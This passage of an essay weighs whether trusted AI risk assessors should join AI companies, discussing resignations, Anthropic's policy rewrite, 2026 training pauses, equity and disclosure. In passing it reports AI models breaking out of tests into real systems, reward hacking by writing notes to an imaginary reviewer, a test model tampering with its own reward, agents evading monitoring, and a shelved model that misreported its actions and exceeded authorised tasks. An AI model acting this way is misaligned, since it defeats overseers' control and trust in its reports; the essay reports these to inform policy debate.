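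Coxon's resignation in September was more of a test. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful. He asked researchers at both companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or demand different conditions. Neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press's request for comment, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

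Hubinger and Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, then supported parts of what he had said. Marks, who stated that he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour. He also mentioned that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and into real companies. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and added that it was not clearly on track to get one.

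Employees in almost any other industry would find it hard to say that about their company's main product and keep their jobs. But Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed Coxon's account of the danger. Neither repeated his charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Marks attributed its conduct to pressure from competitors, much as Anthropic's own leaders do. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to a current employee criticising Anthropic by name. One could read it as an accusation, or as a report of a scientific problem that no company has solved.

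Current staff have been willing to say under their own names that AI may kill everyone and that the industry should slow down. When they have accused their own company of misconduct, they have usually been anonymous or leaving. This could be because companies punish such accusations or staff expect them to, or because employees who think badly of a company leave it. The four anonymous signers and Leike's long private disagreement show that at least some people had criticisms they did not publish under their own names while employed, but not how common this was.

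### What outsiders cannot see

Much criticism never leaves the company. Nanda thought that a well-argued internal memo would often achieve more than a public statement, with less risk. Soares agreed that for a researcher without a public profile, an honest attempt to change colleagues' minds was probably better. The Anthropic employee who favours a moratorium says so regularly at work, but outsiders know this only because he mentioned it.

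The internal disputes that become public are unrepresentative. Outsiders heard about the OpenAI executive's objections because the company dismissed her, and about Mikita Balesni's dealings with evaluators for the same reason. When a manager listens to an objection and postpones a launch, journalists usually have nothing to report. Anyone judging by the known cases alone would therefore overestimate how dangerous it is to object inside these companies and underestimate how often people do it.

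Comparisons between companies are similarly hard to interpret. Nolan observes that before Coxon, departing researchers had aimed most of their public rebukes at OpenAI and few at Anthropic. Anthropic may have behaved better. Its staff may also have been more loyal, or more inclined to believe that attacking the most careful company would help the others, and its severance agreements may have kept a few people quiet before mid-2024.

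How much a listener can infer from an employee's silence depends on how often someone with a serious criticism would publish it. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee has a serious criticism. If 30% of people with one would publish it, her silence should lower that estimate to about 41%. If only 5% would, the estimate should fall to just under 49%. Nobody knows the true figure, but the anonymous signatures and the interview rules that Nanda describes suggest that it is low.

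An outside evaluator could help by running an anonymous survey that asks everyone at a company whether they have a serious safety concern they have not felt able to raise in public. The evaluator could then publish the share who say yes and the share who don't answer. The second figure is essential because Anthropic has already counted a missing answer to one of its own staff surveys as a "no".

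## Whether safety-minded insiders change what companies do

Criticism made only inside a company can still do good if it changes what the company does. An assessor who takes a job at an AI company gives up some of her independence as a critic, so the case for joining depends on whether the difference she makes inside is large enough to make up for what the public loses.

### How much influence would make up for a lost critic

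An example with invented numbers illustrates how much might be enough. Suppose 100 trusted assessors each watch one company, and the company's conduct is bad in half the cases. As in the earlier comparison of an independent and a tied assessor, they would publicly criticise 80% of the bad conduct as outsiders and 40% as employees. If all 100 take jobs at the companies, the public hears 20 criticisms instead of 40, an average loss of 0.2 criticisms per move.

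Suppose also that one such criticism does half as much good as changing one company decision from within. The 20 lost criticisms would then have done as much good as 10 changed decisions, so joining does more good than harm only if the 100 assessors change more than 10 decisions between them. On average, each assessor would need a more than 10% chance of changing one.

The break-even chance is the product of three numbers: the chance that conduct is bad, the fall in the chance that she criticises it, and the value of a criticism, measured in changed decisions. Here it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The table changes one assumption at a time.

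| Assumption changed | Criticisms lost per 100 assessors who join | Chance of changing a decision that each needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10% |
| Conduct is bad 80% of the time | 32 | 16% |
| Conduct is bad 20% of the time | 8 | 4% |
| Employees criticise 70% of bad conduct | 5 | 2.5% |
| Employees criticise 10% of bad conduct | 35 | 17.5% |
| A criticism is worth two changed decisions | 20 | 40% |
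| A criticism is worth a tenth of a changed decision | 20 | 2% |

The answer depends most on the value of a criticism, which Elmore and Karnofsky disagree about. Her faith in public criticism would put her near the 40% row, and his doubts about it would put him near the 2% row. They could therefore give a job applicant opposite advice even if they agreed about everything that happens inside Anthropic.

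The rule leaves out some drawbacks. For example, reassurance from an assessor with ties to the company is weaker evidence, and a famous name makes people trust the company more. It also leaves out some benefits, such as research she could do only at the company. The chance she enters has to be a net figure, so if she has a 15% chance of improving a decision and a 5% chance of making one worse, she should enter 10%. She also has to subtract any of those decisions she could have changed from outside.

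Nobody has measured how likely safety-minded insiders are to change what an AI company does. The evidence is a few cases in which a company changed course, or failed to, and outsiders know something about why.

### OpenAI's board and its Superalignment team

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its directors had more formal power than any safety researcher is likely to have. Four of them voted to remove him, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Three days later Sutskever signed the letter in which staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week of his dismissal.

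Insiders caused both the dismissal and its reversal. The staff may have liked Altman, or distrusted a board that would not explain itself. Many also owned equity, and a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt while he was gone. Microsoft, the largest investor, made their threat to leave together believable by offering them jobs. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without the staff who wanted him back.

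It is also unclear whether the directors were trying to make OpenAI safer. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the company concluded that they had lost trust in Altman, and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the episode is weak evidence about safety advice, but good evidence that formal authority may not be enough. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to appoint a majority of the company's directors. Some critics doubt that the trustees could use that right against popular executives, and nobody has tested whether they could.

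OpenAI's Superalignment team is a clearer case of safety staff not getting what they needed. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling superintelligent AI, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

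The team most likely ended because of the company's priorities, as Leike said, and because the fight over Altman had damaged Sutskever's position. Two of the most senior safety researchers in the industry had a public promise from their employer, and by Leike's account they still could not get what they needed. An assessor who is offered a budget as a reason to join should consider this.

### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

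Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It set out the safeguards the company needed before moving on to models with particular dangerous abilities, and many people took it as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the pledge to pause and relied more on published roadmaps, regular risk reports and outside review.

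Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy. He had pushed for the change for about a year and has taken significant responsibility for it. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves once they reached certain abilities, which its leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He did not think Anthropic should pause alone. He expected a long period in which nobody could show that the risk was low or convincingly show that it was high, and thought a company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm.

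He also thought the distant requirements were distorting safety work. Staff could attempt long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thought Anthropic's safety policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

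Inside advice explains who wrote the new policy and what it says, and Khlaaf's account may partly explain why the company accepted it. Karnofsky was asking Anthropic's leaders to drop a requirement that could have made them lose their place in the AI race. It is much easier to persuade a company to drop such a requirement than to adopt one, so his success doesn't show that he could have persuaded them to do the opposite. His position was also unusual, because the policy was his main job and he is married to the company's president.

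People who valued the pledge would count this as influence in the wrong direction, which is partly why the rule needs a net figure. An assessor who joins a company to make it more careful may come to believe, perhaps correctly, that one of its restrictions does more harm than good. Her reputation will then help the company remove that restriction.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one real success. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes it would not have done so without something very like the policy. The work required busy people in many departments to run the filters cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. They cooperated because the work was a written company goal, and might not have if a single researcher had asked. He is unsure whether the result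 was worth the effort.

The idea for such policies came from outside the companies. Karnofsky developed it with METR in 2023, when he still worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which described his work at the time as finding out which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to notice them early and which protections they would need. His work there produced the commitment that his work inside Anthropic later loosened. Few outsiders have his connections, but his case suggests that an assessor can sometimes influence a company without joining it.

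The rewrite also weakened one way employees can put pressure on Anthropic. One employee has published a partial list of events that would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic asked what could still count as a violation if the company can change the policy whenever a requirement becomes too expensive. A threat to resign restrains an employer only if the employer cannot redefine the conditions that would trigger it.

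### The training pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

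OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down and credits no individual. One was the break-in. The other was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability for which the company's safety framework requires stronger protection. OpenAI's own testers had a large part in the second reason. Based on their evaluations over a few days and on expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

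OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But before July it had not monitored all the training and other work in which its models used tools. The wider monitoring it then introduced adds roughly 20% to the computing power that work uses. Safety staff may have asked for this earlier and been refused, or they may not have thought it necessary, but in either case OpenAI committed the computing power only after the break-in.

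OpenAI has also described the pause as acting on a commitment to slow or stop when it cannot make its systems safe enough. But the company decides for itself what risk is unacceptable, so the accident can explain why it stopped when it did, and the commitment can't.

Several people whose advice might have mattered had left before the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, among recent departures. The tests and rules they left behind may have contributed to the pause, but it also shows that the company could slow down after they had gone. Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and said that companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

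Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal such a pause. It stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after finding that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and after the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. Accidents explain this pause too. Anthropic's staff had not noticed the break-ins when they happened, and investigated only because OpenAI had disclosed its own break-ins.

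Anthropic's record before July is much better evidence that insiders can change things. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three decisions that no publicly known accident had forced on it:

- In February, staff saw signs that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks. It was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, for example. The company threw away three days of training and changed the exercises that had taught it this.
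- In April, the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month while staff tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% as faulty.
- Also in April, the security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features.

Freezing exercises for a month and reassigning 150 engineers are real sacrifices for a company in a race. But Anthropic published this account a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, when it had a strong reason to show that it had been careful. The decisions also made commercial sense, because a model that cheats at its tasks is a worse product and better security protects trade secrets as well as the public. These decisions are good evidence that staff can win resources for safety when it also helps the business, but they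 are little evidence of what happens when the two conflict.

Anthropic also tried to find out what would have happened without this work by deliberately training a model on 80 exercises that staff knew models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad. The company concluded that the spring's work was a major reason its released models are unlikely to behave in more dangerous ways.

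This experiment is a rare attempt to measure what would have happened without the repairs, but it probably exaggerates the difference they made. The experimenters chose all 80 exercises because they were faulty, whereas perhaps a tenth of the exercises in Anthropic's training mixture would have been faulty without the repairs. The experiment also leaves out mistakes that staff made. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors, and staff overlooked the tests that outside partners ran, where the break-ins happened.

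OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September after another accident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Teams of AI agents then tried to escape from the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume.

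Later that month, outsiders reported problems that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. If it did fix them, people who had access to OpenAI but did not work there changed what the company did, and they could tell the public about it afterwards.

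### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

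Of all these episodes, this one comes closest to what people who join companies hope for. Staff tested a model and found it worse than its predecessor, and the company gave up a launch. No known accident involved this model. OpenAI has not said who made the decision or whether anyone opposed it, but without the internal tests the company would have had no reason to treat this model differently from the one before.

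Outside pressure may still have made OpenAI stricter. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. OpenAI had halted training only days before the cancellation, although it described the two decisions as separate. Another incident after a launch would have been very expensive.

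OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it hopes to build later models from the shelved model's base. Customers who let a model work unsupervised want to know what it has done, so a model that misleads them is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. If OpenAI had held back a model that customers would have loved, while a competitor was ahead, the decision would be much stronger evidence of what its safety staff can achieve.

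### What one more insider would add

The shelving suggests that a company with safety staff behaves differently from one without any, but an assessor with a job offer needs to know how much difference one more person would make. Suppose a team of 20 testers gives a company a 90% chance of catching a flaw like the one in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a 21st tester would raise it to 91%. The team is responsible for most of the company's caution, but the new tester adds only one percentage point, far below the 10% in the original example. She could still break even if ten such decisions came up in the time it would have taken her to publish one criticism.

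A senior person may add more than that, because a few people decide what a company tests and which results reach its leaders. But the most senior people in these episodes had mixed success: Karnofsky got his policy, Leike did not get his computing power, and the OpenAI directors lost their fight within a week. In autumn 2026, some of OpenAI's safety researchers wanted outside evaluators to have much wider access, but the company agreed to less.

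The known cases are a poor guide to how often insiders succeed, because most internal disputes never become public. An assessor with a job offer from a company can find out more than the public can. She could privately ask its safety staff about the last few times they wanted something that would have delayed a product, and what happened each time. It would also be informative if they couldn't remember asking for any such thing.

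### Who would take the job instead

Supporters of joining warn that if a trusted assessor turns the job down, someone less careful will take it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the replacement would be to change the company's decisions. Suppose the assessor would have a 20% chance of changing an important decision and the replacement would have a 12% chance. By joining, she adds 8 percentage points, which is less than the 10% she needs.

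The argument would be strongest if companies had trouble finding careful people. OpenAI's head of safety systems had left by mid-August, and by late September Jain had the job and was publicly explaining why a model had failed its safety tests. This does not fit the prediction that a careless person takes over when a careful one leaves. But one case proves little, since a company that kept losing careful people might eventually run out of good successors.

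People have used the same argument to justify founding companies. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about who would control advanced AI if they left it to others, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a more careful company. Each group could reasonably say that someone less careful would otherwise lead, but their decisions put more companies in the race.

Opponents of joining reply that a widely trusted assessor is harder to replace as an outside critic than as an employee. A company that offers a high salary can choose from many applicants who could do the job nearly as well as she could. Only a few people could criticise the company and be believed, because legislators, donors and journalists trust people whose earlier judgements proved sound. Money can't buy that trust, which takes years to earn.

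The reply also needs correcting, because other people may make some of the criticisms she would have made. If someone equally credible would publish a quarter of them, the 20 lost criticisms in the original example become 15, and the chance she needs falls from 10% to 7.5%. Her 8 percentage points would then be just enough. If nobody would replace her, she needs the full 10% and should stay outside.

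The case for joining a company varies from person to person. When an engineer with no public profile joins, the public loses almost nothing, so even a small chance of improving a decision may justify the move. The public loses much more when a famous assessor joins, but she may also have more influence inside, since colleagues and executives already respect her. Some posts may have no close second candidate. Carlsmith could argue this about his own, because few people have spent years writing about both philosophy and the dangers of AI.

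If she joins the company, the journalists and officials who call her now will call someone else, who may be less careful, perhaps too ready to reassure or alarm them. The fear that someone worse will fill a role is therefore also a reason for her to stay where she is.

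## Whether disclosure, divestment and recusal are enough

An assessor may join a company because she expects to do more good inside it than outside. But her tie to the company can silence her, bias her, make people disbelieve her, or give the company an endorsement it has not earned. She can try to limit these problems by disclosing the tie, refusing or selling her shares, recusing herself from some judgements, or deciding before she joins what would make her leave, but none of these safeguards deals with all four.

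| Safeguard | Silence | Bias | Disbelief | False endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the tie | No, but readers know which silences to distrust | No, and it may add to it | May increase it | Partly, for people who read the disclosure |
| Refusing or selling shares | Partly, since she loses less by speaking | Partly, since her salary and colleagues remain | Partly | No |
| Pledging shares to charity | A little | A little, if at all | A little | No |
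| Recusal | No, since withdrawing is a kind of silence | Yes, in the decisions she leaves to others | Yes, for those decisions | No |
| Conditions set before joining | Partly, if she can afford to leave | A little | Partly, if outsiders can check them | Partly |

### Disclosing a tie

Disclosure is easy, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. In 1975 the US senator Philip Hart argued that disclosure was enough for politicians, because voters could then decide whether a conflict had influenced an official. His argument assumes that people know how far to discount what a conflicted person tells them, and that the person doesn't behave worse after disclosing.

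Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain describes the experiment in a dissertation of the same name. The researchers paid 147 students to act as advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value, earning more if the estimate was accurate. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimate was accurate. Others were paid more when it was high, and some of their estimators read a prominent note explaining this.

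The jars held $18.16 on average. Each adviser also gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned more if it was accurate, so the experimenters could compare what advisers believed with what they told the estimators.

| What earned the adviser more | Estimator told? | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | Under $1 |
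| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | Over $7 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. An estimator who read the disclosure therefore had to subtract an extra $4 from the adviser's figure to be no worse informed than one who had not. Cain and colleagues concluded that people generally discount biased advice too little, even after an honest disclosure.

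The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect estimators to discount their suggestions, and so raise them to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

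People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment, not written up at the time, in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States. Some students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high, and others saw one that was 50% too low. Their answers followed the suggestions. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. Readers who learn that an evaluator is friendly with a company may still be influenced by her estimate of the risk.

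Disclosure can even increase trust. Cain points out that when a doctor admits to drug-company funding, a patient may conclude that the doctor is unusually open or unusually knowledgeable. He also cites research in which people readily accepted that doctors in general might be biased, but few could imagine that their own doctor might be. Carlsmith's essay was so candid about Anthropic that some readers may now trust him more than they did before he joined. Even if they are right that he is honest, he could still be biased.

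Researchers have since disagreed about how often disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm. But they argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure is therefore less likely to protect readers of AI assessments, who mostly have to worry about sincere bias.

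The advisers in the original experiment were anonymous, so exaggerating could not damage their reputations. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect in a similar experiment with coin jars, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An AI assessor has a reputation to protect but few competitors. If she works for a company, her readers can't take their business elsewhere, because they don't pay her.

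In the earlier example of two assessors, how much disclosure helps depends on how far listeners correct for the tie. Listeners who didn't know about it were 82% confident after a reassurance that justified only 61%, so they were 21 percentage points too confident. If the assessor discloses her tie but then becomes laxer, passing 75 of 100 bad companies instead of 60, her reassurance justifies only 56% confidence. Listeners who correct fully for the original tie, down to 61%, are then 5 points too confident. Those who make only a third of that correction are 75% confident, which is 19 points too high and little better than without disclosure.

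An assessor should still disclose her ties, because readers who don't know about them can't correct for them. But disclosure helps expert readers most, and they rely on her least. As Cain warns, disclosure rules also give people a reason to avoid whatever triggers them. If evaluators had to disclose only grants, for example, a company could give them free computing power instead.

### The dispute over Carlsmith's shares

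In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity in Anthropic. Scholl thought that people taking a job like Carlsmith's should first make sure they would not lose huge sums if they concluded that further training was unsafe. Ideally, people with influence over risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies, he wrote. He admitted that this would be difficult, and thought it less urgent because staff have much more influence over the value of their own company.

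Scholl had already made the general case in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024). Nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for raising the alarm could lose a lot of money by doing so. Scholl thought companies could avoid this conflict by paying those people in cash.

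Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, because shares could bias his judgement of the evidence and give him a selfish reason to prefer an outcome that was bad for the world. He agreed that refusing the shares would do much to solve this, though a salary can have similar effects on someone afraid to annoy her employer.

He decided to accept the equity anyway, at least for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but also to have security, choose later jobs freely, fund his own projects and help his family, perhaps including children. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He would keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and might give up the shares if his role or the state of AI changed.

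These are good reasons to want money, but most of them aren't reasons to want shares. Carlsmith could support a family or fund a project just as well with cash of equal value, although he would miss any rise in the share price and might lose Anthropic's contribution to employees' donations. Anthropic would have to agree to pay him that way. If replacing shares cost $600,000 a year per person, the total for 50 people would be $30 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The company would also have to specify whose judgement counts as a safety evaluation, which would be useful in itself.

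Carlsmith was unsure what general rule would be best. If safety staff had to refuse shares without receiving more cash, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable. Researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose to work on capabilities instead. This is a strong objection to expecting every safety engineer to give up equity, but a weaker one to expecting it of a few famous assessors, whose judgement matters to many more people.

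Drake Thomas, a shareholder who works on Anthropic's pretraining team, thought that his colleagues distort his judgement far more than his equity does. He had considered irrevocably committing all his shares to charity, or never taking possession of them. He thought that having an employee who was visibly free of this financial bias might help in a crisis, but he didn't expect giving up his shares to improve his own decisions much.

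Another commenter cared more about whether Carlsmith took equity than whether Thomas did, because Carlsmith was more likely to hold a position where people needed to see that he had as few conflicts of interest as possible. Thomas agreed that the case for refusing equity was stronger for Carlsmith, and thought it plausible that Carlsmith should have refused it. But he doubted that refusing would make Carlsmith's thinking much more accurate.

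Carlsmith wrote that he was more concerned about being biased than about looking biased. That is the right priority for his own decisions at Anthropic. But his readers can't observe how biased he is, though they can find out whether he owns shares. Refusing the shares would give readers a fact they could use, even if Thomas is right that it would hardly change what Carlsmith believes.

The commenters also discussed whether owning shares makes a warning more persuasive. One thought it might persuade colleagues, since an employee could tell them that a decision would hurt her as much as them, but would not persuade a suspicious public. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* saw a similar advantage in equity if evaluators were incorruptible, but favoured cash given what AI companies are actually like.

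Paying evaluators in cash would not change the incentives of the executives who receive their findings. Carlsmith noted that a company's leaders have the most equity and the most influence. If an evaluator with no shares recommends delaying a model, the people who decide whether to follow her advice will usually be people who could lose fortunes. Her independence helps the public more if she can also tell outsiders what she recommended.

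### Pledging shares to charity

An employee who accepts shares can pledge to give them away, as Thomas has done with half of his. The pledge is legally binding, though he had not yet had a chance to sell any shares when he described it. According to Thomas, Anthropic adds $3 for every $1 that relatively early employees give, on up to half their equity, and $1 for every $1 that later employees give, on up to a quarter.

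A pledge reduces what an employee stands to lose personally, but the charities then depend on the company too. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $4 million and pledges half, and the company adds a contribution that rises and falls with the share price. With that contribution, the charities will receive $8 million, and she keeps $2 million. If the price halves, she loses $1 million, compared with $2 million if she had pledged nothing, but the charities lose $4 million.

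The effect on her judgement depends on how much she cares about the charities. If she values $4 given to them as much as $1 of her own, their loss matters to her as much as losing another $1 million herself, so she has as much reason to protect the share price as before the pledge. If she cares about them more than that, as someone who joined Anthropic to do good may well, the pledge gives her more reason to protect it. Her motive is admirable, but it can bias her view of the company in the same direction as greed would. Refusing equity altogether would not free her from this bias because, like Thomas, she might still hope that her colleagues' shares would pay for work she believes in.

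Selling early would help more than promising to give later. If a charity sells donated shares the week it receives them, neither the charity nor the donor needs the company to do well for the gift to keep its value. Thomas believed that many staff had instead used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares through their options, because the tax rules made this a powerful way to increase later donations. That may be sensible philanthropy, but it ties the donors more closely to the company in the meantime.

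### Karnofsky's departure from Open Philanthropy

Recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions and somebody else can make them. Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Berger (2024) announced the move in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*.

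Karnofsky said that he no longer had much to do with grants, but that people could easily think he did because he had once overseen them. He thought this was a significant problem, especially since he was married to the president of Anthropic, a major AI company. A researcher who wanted to criticise Anthropic might reasonably have hesitated to apply for money if she thought Karnofsky would help decide. His withdrawal from the decisions was not enough to reassure her, because she couldn't see it. His departure from the funder was much easier to see, although he stayed on its board, at least for the time being.

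At Carnegie, Karnofsky planned to continue his work on safety policies for AI companies. Any rules based on that work would affect his wife's company. In an exchange in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl asked him about this conflict, which Scholl thought might be more alarming in national policy than in grantmaking. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused.

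Karnofsky answered that his wife had no current plan to sell all her equity. He said the decision was hers, and that the shares carried voting rights that could affect how the company was governed. He also thought a sale would make little difference, since nobody married to a company's president could claim to be impartial about it. His new post gave him time to analyse and argue but no power over grants, and he left readers to decide how much his conflict of interest should count against his views. He added that he had publicly said he would pause AI development if it were up to him.

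He had withdrawn from one kind of decision, but he could not do his job without working on AI policy. An assessor whose conflict of interest involves only one company has more options. If a METR researcher is married to an engineer at OpenAI, she can leave OpenAI's models to colleagues and test Google's. But she should not help to compare the two companies, because criticism of Google would make OpenAI look better.

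If the person who understands a company best recuses herself, the public gets a less biased judgement, but from someone who may know less. Recusal therefore suits a large organisation better than a well-known individual whose readers want her opinion in particular. An employee such as Carlsmith could come closest to recusal by no longer giving outsiders an overall verdict on whether Anthropic is careful, and offering only arguments and facts that they can check.

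### Setting conditions before joining

An assessor can also make decisions before she joins that might be harder later. She can write down what would make her resign, live on much less than she earns and keep close friends outside the company. Carlsmith plans to do some version of the last two, and wants to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares or the whole AI industry lose value.

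Living cheaply mainly protects an employee from pressure to stay silent. If she spends a third of her take-home pay, she can save enough in a year to live for two years without a job, so she fears dismissal less. But savings don't protect unvested shares. If she resigns a month before a large block vests, she loses it however little she spends, which is another reason to prefer being paid in cash.

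Friends outside the company may help with bias, particularly if they disagree with her and feel free to say so. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people who worry about their colleagues' influence should make an explicit plan for dealing with it, as well as refusing equity. An assessor could ask a critic of the company to question her once a year about her original reservations, and publish the exchange. She would then have to explain any change of mind to someone outside the company.

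Written conditions for leaving are only as reliable as the person who decides whether they have been met. An employee who has come to admire her company may see a broken commitment as a sensible revision, and Anthropic's changes to its safety policy show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. She could name an outsider to decide instead. If the outsider announced that a condition had been met, she could still stay, but she would have to explain why to the people who trusted her. Few assessors would agree to this, but one who did would give her readers much stronger evidence than a private intention to leave if things went badly.

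### The rules for auditors and judges

American regulators began by asking auditors to disclose more. Cain recounts that in 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, made audit firms reveal how much each client paid them and for what. By then, many firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after its auditor had failed to correct or expose huge errors in its accounts. Lawmakers added further disclosure rules, but they also restricted the ties themselves, for example by separating auditing from consulting, as Loewenstein and colleagues mention. The main rules for auditors of listed American companies now include:

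- **Shares:** people who work on an audit may not own any shares in the client, and nor may their spouses.
- **Other business:** the firm may not sell the client many kinds of consulting.
- **Rotation:** the partner in charge must hand the client over after five years.
- **Waiting period:** if someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or takes a senior finance post there within about a year, the firm may not carry out the next audit.
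- **Arrivals:** someone who moves from the client to the audit firm may not help to audit any period when he worked for the client.

The ban on shares would suit AI assessors well because it is easy to follow, outsiders can verify it, and it covers spouses, whose wealth an assessor usually shares. The rule on arrivals would also be easy to adopt. Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, and under this rule he could assess OpenAI or Anthropic's later conduct, but not decisions Anthropic made while he worked there.

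Rotation suits AI evaluation less well, because five years is a very long time in AI and a much shorter limit would waste knowledge that only a few evaluators have. Gujarat's limit on how long an auditor could work for one factory did not prevent false reports either.

US federal judges must withdraw from a case if anyone could reasonably question their impartiality, or if they, their spouse or a child living with them has a financial interest in one of the parties, however small. Shares that a judge owns through an ordinary investment fund don't normally count. The same exception makes sense for assessors, since almost any pension fund holds shares in some technology companies.

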